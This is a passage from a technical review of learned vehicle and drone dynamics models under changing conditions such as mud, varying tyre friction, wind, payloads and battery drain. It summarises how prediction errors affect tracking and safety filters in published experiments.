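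The fixed model was trained on data from the real truck, which slides more easily than the simulated one, so its errors made the planner safe but too cautious. Naive updating made the model dangerous, probably because it learned correctly that the simulated truck had grip to spare, then applied this to manoeuvres where it had none to spare. The case meets all three criteria from the first section if the slip limit inside the planner counts as the constraint. However, the crash happened in simulation, and Williams and colleagues never used naive updating on the real truck.

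### Mud and a day of wear

The fixed model in the mud test was trained only on data from a clean truck on a dry track. Mud on the tyres reduced their grip, and more than 10 kg of it stuck to the truck, which normally weighs 21 kg. An expert human driver drove five laps in a little over two and a half minutes, at speeds above 50 km/h and slip angles above 60 degrees. The learned models made predictions during the drive but did not control the truck, so the test does not show whether a planner would have crashed in the mud.

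In the mud test, the fixed model's error was 2.11, compared with 0.79 on the slow clockwise laps. Some of that increase must come from harder driving, which produces larger accelerations and larger errors. The fixed model's error was even higher on the day of autonomous driving, when there was no mud. The mud test does show that updating the model helps in conditions absent from the training data, since it cut the error by almost 40 per cent within a few laps.

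The full-day test covered about 18 km in just over an hour of driving, spread over four and a half hours. The track was damp in the morning and drier in the afternoon, when it had less grip. The tyres wore down, and the batteries repeatedly ran flat and were replaced with full ones, so the model had to keep relearning similar dynamics. Here the pseudo-rehearsal model did drive the truck, at up to 50 km/h. Its error while driving was 2.54, somewhat higher than in the table, because the researchers chose a more cautious learning rate for when the model was in control. This is good evidence that an adapting model can stay usable through slow change, though a day at one track includes few unexpected conditions.

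### Grip that drops within a lap

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023), in *Adaptive Planning and Control with Time-Varying Tire Models for Autonomous Racing*, simulated a 1:43-scale race car whose tyres lost friction over several laps. Their program learns the force curves of the front and rear tyres from recent motion, estimates the friction from their peaks, and sets the target speeds to match. Without adaptation, the car spent 4.32 seconds outside the track and at one point had to stop to regain control. Updating only the model reduced the time outside the track to 2.84 seconds, because the old target speeds were still too high for the remaining friction. Updating both the model and the target speeds reduced it to 0.46 seconds.

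They also reduced the friction all at once, as sudden heavy rain might. The adapting car crossed the outer boundary at first, then slowed down and stayed on the track. Without adaptation, the car lost control at several points. The initial crossing is hard to avoid with this method, because the high end of the force curve can be wrong until the tyres slip enough to correct it. In a second, more detailed simulator, the car without adaptation left the track after about 60 seconds and hit an obstacle.

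*AD-MPCC* (2026) reports a similar result on a road whose peak friction varies between 0.7 and 1.2. Only one of four controllers finished, and it was the one that fully re-estimated its tyre parameters during the lap. The other three, with fixed or partly adapted models, crashed on the first slippery stretch (peak friction 0.75). On that stretch, the successful controller's estimate of one peak-force parameter fell only from 1.55 to about 1.45.

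### Learning several surfaces in advance

Another approach is to train the model on several surfaces and infer the current one from the car's recent motion. A model without information about the surface learns an average. *Improving Deep Dynamics Models for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Latent Mapping* (2023) reports that, on real tracks, the averaged model overestimated how fast the car could take certain corners on slippery surfaces, and its plans caused the car to drift off the track unexpectedly. Adding a map of the surfaces to the model reduced these violations and gave faster laps.

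Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on sequences of past states and actions from dry roads and snow. The dry data came from the Thunderhill racetrack in California and the low-friction data from a test site near the Arctic Circle (Spielberg 2022, *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*). The network predicted motion better than a physics model on each surface. The physics model did worst on the combined data, where it was a rather weak baseline because it had to use one average set of parameters. In a later ice-racing test, with higher speeds and more variation in grip and curvature, a planner using the network kept the car within 20 cm of its path.

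*Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) trained a similar network at friction values from 0.4 to 1.0 and found that its predictions were accurate at values missing from the training set. This is evidence that the network can interpolate between known surfaces, but weaker evidence that it can predict accurately on surfaces outside that range.

Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee (2026), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction*, measured what the recent motion can reveal. Their controller has no equations of motion or neural network. It finds a weighted combination of recorded stretches of driving that matches the last moments of the car's motion, and takes the continuation of that combination as its prediction. In simulation, the median position errors over the next second were:

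| True friction | Data from the same friction | Data from the other friction | Both pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12.7 cm | 42.5 cm | 18.8 cm |
| 1.1 | 23.6 cm | 51.7 cm | 24.6 cm |

Pooling works well on average, but in laps on a track with several friction zones, its prediction fell furthest behind as the car entered a manoeuvre and just after the friction changed, when the past motion did not yet indicate the new grip. A safety filter most needs a correct prediction at these moments.

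The controller has more trouble ruling out the wrong surface when the car is on the slippery one, and mistaking it for the high-grip surface would lead the controller to drive too fast. On the slippery surface, recordings from the high-grip surface still match the car's recent motion fairly well. When the car is on the high-grip surface, the low-grip recordings match poorly and receive little weight. This is probably because a car with good grip can make most of the motions that a car with poor grip makes, but not vice versa.

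In the simulated low-friction zone, the controller with data from the wrong surface had the worst predictions but the smallest deviation from the racing line, because two errors happened to cancel. On 1:18-scale cars with a slippery film over their tyres, data from the wrong surface doubled the deviation from 1.5 to 3.0 cm. The controller also failed on a simulated Nürburgring when 68 per cent of the required speed profile exceeded the speeds in its data, but it completed the laps when speed was capped at 20 m/s.

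### Estimate the friction or adapt the whole model?

Engineers disagree about whether a car should update a physics model or a general neural network when the road surface changes. A physics model needs new values for only a few parameters, chiefly friction, and its equations then apply to manoeuvres the car has not tried recently. A neural network can represent effects that the equations omit, but it has far more to relearn.

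*Agile Mobility with Rapid Online Adaptation via Meta-learning and Uncertainty-aware MPPI* (Kalaria, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2023 tyre-curve method, which Kalaria also worked on, with a meta-learned network. Meta-learning here means training across simulated cars with random masses, tyres and delays to find starting weights that need only a few updates to model any one car well. The table shows the average distance from the intended path.

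| Condition | Meta-learned network | Physics model with adapted parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real car, tape on tyres | 0.14 m | 0.13 m |
| Real car, mat surface | 0.12 m | 0.09 m |
| Real car, towed weights | 0.13 m | 0.14 m |
| Real car, plastic tyres | 0.12 m | 0.73 m, hit a wall |
| Simulated car, friction falling from 1 to 0.7 | 0.15 m | 0.13 m |
| Simulated car, mud | 0.42 m | 0.89 m |

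The physics model is slightly better than the network when only friction changes. It does much worse on plastic tyres and in mud, where the wheels slip lengthwise, because its equations assume no such slip. The mud comparison somewhat favours the network, which received the lengthwise slip as an extra input, but the physics model needs the car's mass and dimensions in advance.

On an oval track with only left turns, the network came to predict that steering right might produce the fast rotation the planner needed, so the planner sometimes steered right and the car jumped suddenly off the path. Kalaria and colleagues trained several networks and penalized each plan by how much their predictions disagreed, which cut the average deviation from 0.33 to 0.22 m. A physics model with the same equations for left and right turns cannot easily make this mistake, and it averaged 0.14 m in the same test.

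Tsuchiya and colleagues tried meta-learning on alternating surfaces. They trained their model on a cement floor, then drove on an oval that was half rubber mat and half foam, with more grip on the rubber. Over ten tests of 18 laps, the average control error was 58.99 for the fixed model, 48.57 with naive updating and 44.11 with a method that stores good starting weights for surfaces it has already encountered. The fixed model cut inside the corners on rubber because the car responded to steering more than predicted. The researchers supplied the algorithm with the location where each surface began, so it did not have to detect the change. They left slippery roads for later work.

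Flexible models also performed better in some conditions in tests on full-size cars. *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (Toyota Research Institute, 2024) reports that a network updated during driving enabled a Lexus LC 500 to drift, and to adapt after engineers changed its tyres. Earlier controllers with physics models could not complete the drift tests on this car. *One Model to Drift Them All* (Djeumou, Lew and colleagues, 2025) combines physics with a diffusion model, a generative network that here learns the range of possible vehicle behaviour. A single model of this kind drifted both a Toyota Supra and the Lexus on different tyres and road conditions, and generalised to unseen conditions better than models specialised for each task.

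In The Engineer's *US team demonstrates extreme autonomy on the racetrack*, J. Christian Gerdes, the senior author of the Stanford work, argued for using physics to help structure and check the network, which could then learn from large amounts of data. In *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2022), a network with physics built in was far more accurate than a plain one on low-friction roads. The paper's controller lowered the target speed when the model's estimate of tyre stiffness became uncertain. But at a constant target speed and a friction coefficient of 0.4, every controller in the comparison lost stability, including the one with the more accurate model.

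For a safety filter, the choice depends on which errors its designer can bound. Friction has a known physical range, so the designer can plan for the lowest plausible value. It is harder to justify an error bound for a network that changes constantly. However, a bound on friction alone would not have accounted for the plastic tyres.

A third option is to train the controller on many possible tyres instead of adapting it. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) picks new tyre parameters at random for each training run, including a peak-force parameter between 0.3 and 0.4. The controller can then tolerate variation within those ranges, but a road with much less grip would fall outside them.

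### Predictive filters for race cars

Tearle and colleagues built a separate filter for a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. It follows the predictive design described in the first section and searches 80 times a second for a 60-step plan covering 0.75 seconds of driving. The filter kept the car on the track when a person with a joystick deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall. It also protected the car while a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller, intervening often in the first round of training and hardly at all by the fifth.

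In these tests, the driver was learned, while the filter used a physics model with fixed tyre parameters. Tearle and colleagues report no test on a surface with different grip. They also softened the track limits and the condition on the final state so that the search always returns a plan, even when the best plan leaves the track slightly. If D were overestimated, the filter could accept a corner entry for which the real tyres have no safe continuation. Softening would then only reduce the size of the predicted violation.

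Later safety filters for cars driven at the limit of their tyres' grip rely more on learning. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) trains a filter to keep a car within 3 m of the centreline on an oval with 12 m bends. The training data come from a physics model of the car, so the filter has that model's grip assumption built in.

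## Neural flight models under new winds, payloads and ground effect, 2018–2026

A drone's motion depends on the air around it and on what it carries. From 2018 onwards, researchers trained neural networks to predict the forces that the standard flight equations leave out. Most of these networks help a controller follow a path, and the tests measure tracking error, the distance between the drone and its path. A few of the newest flight tests also include a safety filter, so they can show whether a wrong force prediction leads to a safety violation.

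### How the ground, wind and loads change the forces

A propeller lifts a drone by pushing air down. Close to the ground the air cannot escape freely, and the same propeller speed produces more lift. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, give a standard formula for steady flow:

thrust near the ground = thrust in open air / (1 − μ(D/8z)²).

D is the propeller's diameter, z is its height above the ground, and μ is 1 for a single propeller but has to be tuned for several. With μ = 1, the extra lift is 1.6 per cent at a height of one diameter, 6.7 per cent at half a diameter and 33 per cent at a quarter. Most of the effect occurs in the last few centimetres above the ground. A landing drone also stirs up unsteady air, which the formula does not include.

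The force of the wind on a drone depends on the drone's airspeed, tilt and rotor speeds. In a simple drag model, the force grows with the square of the airspeed, so a hovering drone meets about four times as much force in a 12 m/s wind as in a 6 m/s wind. The drone has to lean into the wind to stay in place. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows from flight data that a new wind therefore changes the drone's usual tilt as well as the forces on it. Distance from the training data may thus give some warning of a strong, steady wind, but it is less useful for a sudden gust because the force changes before the tilt does.

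A rigidly attached load adds mass and inertia, so the same thrust produces less acceleration. The resulting model error grows with thrust, so it is largest during the backup manoeuvre. If a drone's maximum thrust is 1.6 times its empty weight and it carries 35 per cent extra mass, a model that ignores the load overestimates upward acceleration by 3.4 m/s² in a hover and by 4.1 m/s² at full thrust.

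A load on a string also changes the form of the equations, because its position and swing affect the drone but are not part of the drone's own state. The same state and action can therefore give different results from one moment to the next. On a fixed pivot, a load swings back and forth in about 0.85 seconds on an 18 cm string and about 1.1 seconds on a 30 cm string. *Learn Structure, Adapt on the Fly* (2026) covers drones with a robotic arm, whose posture also changes the inertia. The paper's network learns the combined leftover force without separating its causes, and a small correction layer adapts to new payloads in flight.

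### Neural Lander and the limit on slope

Shi and colleagues had an expert pilot fly a 1.47 kg quadrotor for 350 seconds, partly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m and partly in random motions. They subtracted gravity and the expected thrust from the force implied by the measured motion, then trained a network with four hidden layers to predict the remaining force from the height, velocity, attitude and motor commands. In flight, the controller calculates the total force needed to follow the path and subtracts the network's prediction.

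The prediction and the motor command depend on each other, so the controller feeds the previous command into the network at every step. The commands settle only if the network's output changes slowly enough as the command changes.

Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

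Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most σ(W), its largest singular value. The layer then sets negative values to zero, which cannot increase the difference. With four hidden layers there are five matrices, so L is at most the product of their five values of σ. During training, the method replaces each matrix with

W · γ^(1/5) / σ(W),

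which keeps L at or below a chosen γ. Five matrices that each stretch differences by a factor of 2 could together magnify a small difference 32 times. After normalisation with γ = 1, they cannot magnify it at all.

The training flight covered vertical speeds from −1 to 1 m/s. Shi and colleagues compared networks with and without normalisation at descent speeds of up to 2 m/s. The normalised network's predictions were much smoother and remained sensible in the faster descents. In flight, the network without normalisation could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash. Shi and colleagues do not report how many crashes occurred or link them to the unfamiliar speeds. The crashes are therefore evidence that a learned controller can become unstable, but not a clean test of distribution shift.

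A learned force model can still be wrong when its slope is limited to γ. If its error at a training point is e and the true force has a Lipschitz constant of K, its error at a distance r from that point can be as large as e + (γ + K)r. If the wind changes, the error can be large even at the training point itself.

In ten take-offs and landings, the ordinary controller left the drone 13 cm above the floor because of the extra lift there, whereas Neural Lander brought it all the way down. On a path that passed just above a table, Neural Lander reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. For that test, Shi and colleagues trained a new network on flights near the table and gave it the drone's horizontal position, so it learned where the table was. If someone moved the table, the controller would presumably still reduce thrust at the old location to offset lift that was no longer there, and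 the drone would sink.

These tests had no safety constraint. Under the accompanying proof, the tracking error settles within a distance proportional to the network's largest force error. A new wind can increase that force error, and the controller does not check for this. Shi and colleagues left wind to future work.

### Neural-Fly at twice the training wind speed

Several of the same researchers then built Neural-Fly, which splits the unknown force into two parts:

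f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w).

Here x is the drone's velocity, attitude and rotor commands, and w is the wind. The network φ captures patterns common to all winds and stays fixed in flight. The 12 coefficients in a, four for each direction of force, adapt to the current wind.

The training data came from two minutes of flight in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. Because the drone leans further in stronger wind, φ could learn to identify the wind from the tilt and absorb effects that belong in a. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to identify the wind from φ's output, and trained φ to predict forces well while making the wind hard to identify.

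In flight, the coefficients follow

da/dt = −λa − PφᵀR⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs,

where y is the measured leftover force and s combines the position and velocity errors. The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero, the middle term corrects the force prediction, and the last responds to tracking error. The matrices P and R set how strongly the coefficients respond. With only 12 numbers to update, a credit-card-sized computer on board can do this 50 times a second.

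The drone weighed about 2.5 kg and flew a figure-eight 2.5 m wide, completing each lap in 6.28 seconds. The table shows the mean tracking error over six laps. One comparison method uses Neural-Fly's adaptation without a learned φ. Another, called INDI, estimates the leftover force directly from recent acceleration.

| Wind | Neural-Fly | Adaptation without learning | INDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
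| 0 m/s | 2.9 cm | 5.0 cm | 6.3 cm |
| 4.2 m/s | 3.7 cm | 5.7 cm | 5.9 cm |
| 8.5 m/s | 5.3 cm | 6.9 cm | 8.2 cm |
| 12.1 m/s | 8.7 cm | 11.2 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s | 6.9 cm | 12.1 cm | 10.3 cm |

Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind, including those well above its training range. Even a φ trained on a different, smaller drone gave an error of 9.4 cm in the strongest wind. This is good evidence that a learned model can extrapolate when its structure suits the problem. But Neural-Fly's advantage over INDI shrank from 54 per cent in still air to 14 per cent at 12.1 m/s. The learned patterns probably fit less well at that speed, though delays in the drone's other controllers also matter more in stronger wind.

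### Flights with a suspended load

In *Model-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Flight with Suspended Payloads*, Belkhale, Li and colleagues (2020) attached loads of 10 to 15 g to an 80 g drone. A pilot collected about 1.1 hours of data with strings of 18 and 30 cm. The researchers trained a neural model with an extra input representing the load's unknown properties. The drone estimates this input from its latest motion, then plans five steps ahead, four times a second.

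Belkhale and colleagues tested the drone with the two string lengths used in training, without specifying which was attached. The drone had to move the load along a circle, a square and a figure-eight, with five trials for each combination of path and string. The adaptive model's average error was between 24 and 29 pixels in the camera image, compared with 66 to 90 for a conventional controller. A learned model without adaptation failed every trial because the load left the camera's view, which the researchers counted as a failure whether or not the drone crashed. That model was a weak baseline because it received only the load's current position and apparent size, with no record of its swing.

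They also tested strings of 21 and 27 cm, after adding a few minutes of data from a 24 cm string. The test measured only tracking error, which ranged from 17 to 40 pixels and was slightly lower in each case than that of a model that received the last eight states and actions. These lengths lie between the training lengths, so the test shows interpolation to new loads. It did not cover longer strings or much heavier loads.

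In a longer flight, the drone picked up a load with a magnet, delivered it and returned. The program discarded its old data at each pick-up and drop-off so that, unlike in the Berkeley fan experiment, old measurements could not hold back the new estimate.

### Faster adaptation in 2026

Newer models are designed to adapt quickly without disturbing everything the network has learned. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) keep the trained weights fixed and adjust only a small matrix in each layer, along the directions in which that layer has the greatest effect. Their quadrotor adapted on board to a payload of 35 per cent of its own weight while following a path.

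Kombo, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds*, also keep an offline model fixed and learn a separate correction in flight. The correction improved prediction and tracking in both a uniform wind and a wake, and it helped more where the fixed model was less accurate. By contrast, *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) retrains its whole correction network on a moving window of recent flight data.

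An estimator's uncertainty shrinks after many consistent measurements, which makes it slow to respond when the payload changes. *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation* (2026) therefore raises the uncertainty again whenever the estimator's predictions stop matching the motion. All four papers focus on prediction and control performance, so they provide little information about how often the drones would have broken a safety limit.

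### When tracking error becomes a violation

A tracking error violates a constraint when its component towards an obstacle exceeds the clearance. O'Connell and colleagues flew Neural-Fly through gates with a minimum clearance of about 10 cm, in winds of up to 4.9 m/s, which were within the training range. In a 12.1 m/s wind on the figure-eight, the mean error was 8.7 cm with a standard deviation of about 3.6 cm, so errors above 10 cm must have been common. Errors of that size would be harmless in open air but would risk a collision in a gate.

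A safety filter may also increase tracking error by design. *Safe Learning-based Tracking Control for Quadrotors under Wind Disturbances* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a drone that leaves its path to avoid obstacles and then returns to it. The filter uses a Gaussian process to estimate how large the wind's effect could be.

Small tracking errors can also hide a shrinking safety margin. The drone in the Neural Lander tests has a maximum thrust of 1.6 times its weight, according to O'Connell and colleagues. With extra mass equal to a fraction p of its own, its greatest upward acceleration is

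a = 9.81 × (1.6/(1 + p) − 1) m/s².

Suppose it is sinking at 2 m/s and its filter triggers full thrust at the last moment that would be safe without a load. Ignoring ground effect and the time the motors take to respond, the result is:

| Extra mass | Thrust needed to hover | Greatest upward acceleration | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% of maximum | 5.9 m/s² | 0.34 m | 0 |
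| 20% | 75% | 3.3 m/s² | 0.61 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 35% | 84% | 1.8 m/s² | 1.10 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 50% | 94% | 0.65 m/s² | 3.06 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 60% | 100% | 0 | Cannot stop | 2.0 m/s |

With 35 per cent extra mass, an adaptive controller can learn the new weight and hover with almost no tracking error. If the path then requires an upward acceleration of 3 m/s², the drone falls short by 1.2 m/s² and is 10 cm below its path after 0.4 seconds. As with the car on the slippery road, a corrected model helps only if the filter has it early enough, in this case while it can still limit the descent speed. O'Connell and colleagues say learning-based control near such thrust limits needs further research, and suggest combining Neural-Fly with a planner that accounts for them.

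### Flights with a safety constraint

Real flights can slightly cross a filter's boundary even without a deliberate disturbance. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone flew down a cluttered hallway and met all the original constraints, but its combined barrier function sometimes fell slightly below zero. The paper attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations.

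*From Space to Time* (2025) prepares for wind by training a safety value function in advance on many disturbance strengths. The function takes the size of the disturbance as an input, and the paper includes a hardware test. The filter still needs an estimate of the wind, which the paper says is difficult to get without an airflow sensor because single-step errors from the tracking cameras are too noisy. *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation* (2026) instead carries a Gaussian process's uncertainty through each plan and into the constraints. Its flights on a small Crazyflie drone mainly test whether the computation is fast enough.

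Pan and colleagues report how often their learned filter actually failed to keep its distance. Their drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles while fans produced a wind of 7.6 m/s on part of its path. The filter updated its neural force model twice a second and its conformal error bound ten times a second, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. The results are averages over five flights:

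| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance from the obstacle surface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case bound estimated in flight, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Two earlier adaptive filters | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural model, first trained after about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural model, first trained after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural model trained in advance on 150 s of data | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
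| Same model after another 150 s of data | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

In a 150-second flight, 53 per cent is about 80 seconds and 1.43 per cent about 2. The earlier adaptive filters could represent the unknown force only as fixed patterns with adjustable strengths, and they failed when the force changed sharply. The neural filter did far better but still broke the limit occasionally. Starting it after only four seconds of data produced more violations, including the deepest one. This resembles the Berkeley drone's oversized safe set after ten seconds of data. The additional training in the last row brought the drone closer to the obstacles and increased violations, although the fans had not changed.

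*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large bank of physics models, each with different values for the unknown forces, instead of a trained network. At every step, the filter adds up each model's prediction errors over only the last few measurements. It then enforces the barrier condition for the model that fits best, or for every model that fits nearly as well. The safety guarantee requires that the filter keep at least one model that predicts conditions at least as dangerous as the real ones, and that some action satisfy all the enforced conditions.

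On a Crazyflie, the bank contained 250,000 models and the filter used the last three measurements, or 0.06 seconds of flight. A fan pushed the hovering drone towards an obstacle. With a fixed model that assumed no wind, the drone crashed after about 8 seconds. The adaptive filter kept it safe for more than twice as long. When the drone flew past the obstacle, the fixed-model filter broke the limit in six of eight flights and the adaptive filter in none. With a load swinging on a rope, the fixed-model filter again broke the limit. The adaptive filter did not, so the researchers also cut the rope in flight to test a sudden change. The fixed model was set by hand rather than learned, as in the Berkeley fan test.

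In a simulation by AL-Sunni and colleagues, a drone carried 30 per cent extra mass through gates in a wind that repeatedly reversed. The adaptive filter brought it safely to the goal from all 26 starting points. Three other adaptive filters, which treated the whole disturbance as an added force, did so from between 62 and 88 per cent of them. Before every collision under those three, the filter had found no action that met its conditions near an obstacle, and the program had then passed on the task controller's command unchanged. That controller steered straight for the goal and ignored obstacles. A filter with fixed worst-case bounds had no collisions, but only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and did not return.

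## Robots that change with wear, heat, battery charge and load, 2018–2026

A robot's behavior can diverge from its model even when its task and surroundings stay the same, because the robot itself changes. Gears wear, battery voltage falls, joint friction varies with temperature, and a new load adds weight. AutoRally's day-long test combined several of these changes with a drying track. Other researchers have studied them one at a time, mostly on small drones and slow ground robots.

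### Why the data still look familiar

A machine's next state depends on more than its present state and action:

next state = f(x, u, θ).

θ is everything about the machine that the state x leaves out, such as the battery's voltage or the friction in a joint. Engineers fit the model to data collected at a particular value of θ. As on the slippery road, a later change in θ changes the prediction error but not the distance from the training data, which depends only on x and u.

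Feedback control can partly reveal a weak battery, because the drone needs stronger motor commands to hold its height. *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a network to predict the motion of a small Crazyflie drone. At fast control rates, the drone's motion became clearly biased once the battery fell below 3.65 V. Yet adding the voltage to the network's inputs changed its error by less than 1 per cent, probably because the other inputs already reflected it. A distance measure that includes motor commands might therefore detect a weak battery. But a strong command at zero vertical speed also occurs at the start of every climb on a full battery, so the measure may still miss the weak one.

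### Falling battery voltage

*L1Quad* (2023) states that, for the same motor command, a drone's thrust is proportional to the square of its battery voltage. A lithium polymer cell drops from 4.2 V when full to about 3.2 V at the lowest healthy charge, which would reduce thrust by 42 per cent. In the paper's hover test, the drone sank as the battery drained, but it stayed at 1 m when an adaptive controller corrected for the loss.

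The drone in the payload example of the previous section could lift 1.6 times its weight and needed 0.34 m to stop a descent of 2 m/s. If those figures are for a full battery, the square rule gives stopping distances of 0.66 m at 3.8 V and 1.16 m at 3.6 V, and below about 3.3 V the drone cannot stop at all. Small drones drain their batteries quickly. In *NanoBench*, Ullah and Baca (2026) recorded Crazyflies hovering from 4.2 V down to 3.1 V in 101 to 134 seconds.

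Many flight controllers compensate for falling battery voltage by driving the motors harder, which keeps ordinary flight close to the model's predictions. They can no longer compensate once the motors reach full power, and a backup controller that commands full thrust starts at that limit. A model that badly overestimates emergency thrust could therefore pass online validation during gentle flight.

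The emergency manoeuvre also lowers the battery's voltage. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) fitted a battery model to measurements from a 38-gram Crazyflie. Their coefficients imply that sustained full power lowers a fully charged battery's voltage from 4.2 V to about 3.6 V, with most of the drop in the first half second.

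They then trained three controllers in simulation and flew them without a safety filter. One had the standard limit on thrust commands, one had a limit 25 per cent higher, and one had the higher limit and a voltage reading. On a tight circle at 3.84 m/s, their tracking errors were 14.3, 8.5 and 7.2 cm respectively. The standard limit is a kind of safety margin, and here it made tracking worse. At 4.08 m/s, however, the controller with the higher limit and no voltage reading did worse than the one with the standard limit, although a replay suggested that the cause was saturated motors rather than an unexpected voltage.

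The voltage reading helped here but not in the 2019 work, perhaps because these drones flew close to their thrust limit, where voltage determines how much thrust is left. A drone can also infer the limit from its motion. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) uses a learned world model to estimate its maximum rotor speed. On an over-discharged battery, the estimate fell, the drone changed its flight path, and it completed all five laps, including the inverted loops.

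The test data still don't cover a weak battery, because Ullah and Baca trained their learned models on flights above 3.8 V and tested them on flights between 3.8 and 4.2 V. Their results do show how a check can miss a thrust error. A physics model with fixed thrust coefficients had a position error of only 0.3 mm after one 10-millisecond step but 636 mm after half a second, which Ullah and Baca attribute to small thrust errors that compound. The velocity errors, 0.05 m/s after one step and 2.57 m/s after fifty, fit a steady acceleration error of about 5 m/s², or half of gravity. A validation rule that compared positions one step ahead would barely register the error, while one that compared velocities would detect it at once.

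### Heat, friction and a tool in the hand

Measurements of heat degrading a learned safety model are harder to find. Heat can also affect the sensors used for validation. *Model Based In Situ Calibration with Temperature compensation* (2018) reports that a robot's force sensors drift roughly linearly as its motors warm them, and adds a temperature term to the calibration. Without it, a warm sensor could make a correct model look wrong or hide a real error. The correction assumes the sensor only gets warmer while the robot is working.

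*Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (2024) describes a humanoid robot that limits its joint torques to keep the predicted temperature inside each motor within the rated value. This constraint depends on a thermal model that can become outdated. If the model underestimates heating, the robot can overheat a motor while the predicted temperature stays within the limit. The robot therefore relearns the thermal parameters as it works and treats a change in them as a possible sign of a faulty motor. This check is useful for any adaptive model, which might otherwise adjust to a fault without anyone noticing.

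A load can suddenly change a robot's dynamics. *Deep Predictive Model Learning with Parametric Bias* (2024) gives its network a small extra input that represents the current condition of the robot's body, and updates only that input during operation. When the robot's hand grasps a tool, the hand's dynamics change and the prediction error jumps, which the robot can use to detect contact.

### A 900 kg robot that keeps a record of its runs

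In *Experience Recommendation for Long Term Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, McKinnon and Schoellig (2018) drove a 900 kg wheeled robot along the same path many times. Between runs, they loaded it with 180 kg of gravel or multiplied its turn commands by 0.7 so that it turned too little. The planner must keep the robot within a set distance of the path, with a margin based on the learned model's uncertainty, so the constraint depends on a learned error bound.

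The robot stores data from every run. As it drives, it fits a Gaussian process to each stored run's data from the stretch of path it has just covered, and compares the predictions with its last 30 measurements, which cover three seconds of driving. It rejects a run if too many measurements lie more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If the model is correct and the measurements are independent, the chance of at least one such outlier in 30 is about 8 per cent and the chance of two or more is 0.3 per cent, so two outliers are enough for rejection at the 5 per cent threshold McKinnon and Schoellig chose. From the runs that pass, the robot picks the one that best fits the recent data and uses that run's data from the path ahead. If no run passes, it discards ten data points at a time until only a cautious starting model remains.

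Just after a change in steering, the prediction error was up to 2.5 times higher for a model that used only the latest run. Over 30 runs with a change every second run, using the stored runs reduced the planner's total penalty, mainly for tracking errors and abrupt commands, by 37 per cent. The gravel had little effect, since the robot handled much the same loaded as empty. On rougher ground, the Gaussian process did no better than the starting model, even with data from the same configuration, but the robot stayed within its limits.

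The robot needed a full run to learn a new condition. In *Learn Fast, Forget Slow* (2018), the same two researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a linear model that learns on two timescales. The fast part updates the model with every new measurement, ten times a second, and multiplies the weight of older data by 100/101 each time. Old data therefore lose half their influence in about seven seconds. The slow part adds data from earlier runs about the path ahead, with

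weight of a run = p(recent data | that run) / p(recent data | best-matching run).

A run that explains the recent data one-hundredth as well as the best run gets a weight of 0.01. The robot discards the added data after each planning step, so only the fast part carries over to the next step.

To compare the errors with the predicted uncertainty, McKinnon and Schoellig then divided each error by the model's standard deviation and took the root mean square over the three-second forecast. A score near 1 is ideal, and a score above 2 means the model is overconfident. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin meant to fail 5 per cent of the time would fail about 32 per cent of the time at a score of 2.

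The data came from 16 runs over sand, gravel and concrete, with various loads and steering changes. When the robot was loaded and turned 20 per cent more than commanded, the Gaussian processes frequently scored above 2. Retuning one of them on the latest 100 measurements generally reduced its prediction error but made it overfit in this condition. The linear model's scores stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. Its noise estimate can grow when new data don't fit the model, unlike the variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings.

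This is good evidence that a learned error bound can become too narrow after the machine changes. It is not a recorded filter failure, because the comparison used logged drives and the overconfident models were not steering.

In a separate driving test, the researchers halved the turn commands from the start of the second lap, which had roughly the effect of a flat tyre. With fast learning alone, the robot swung wide at the change and then recovered. With slow learning alone, it swung wide on the first run and improved only gradually on later ones, because its starting model was now wrong. The combination had the smallest errors because the change always came at the same place, so the robot could use earlier runs to prepare for it.

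### Learned bounds for a fleet of small robots

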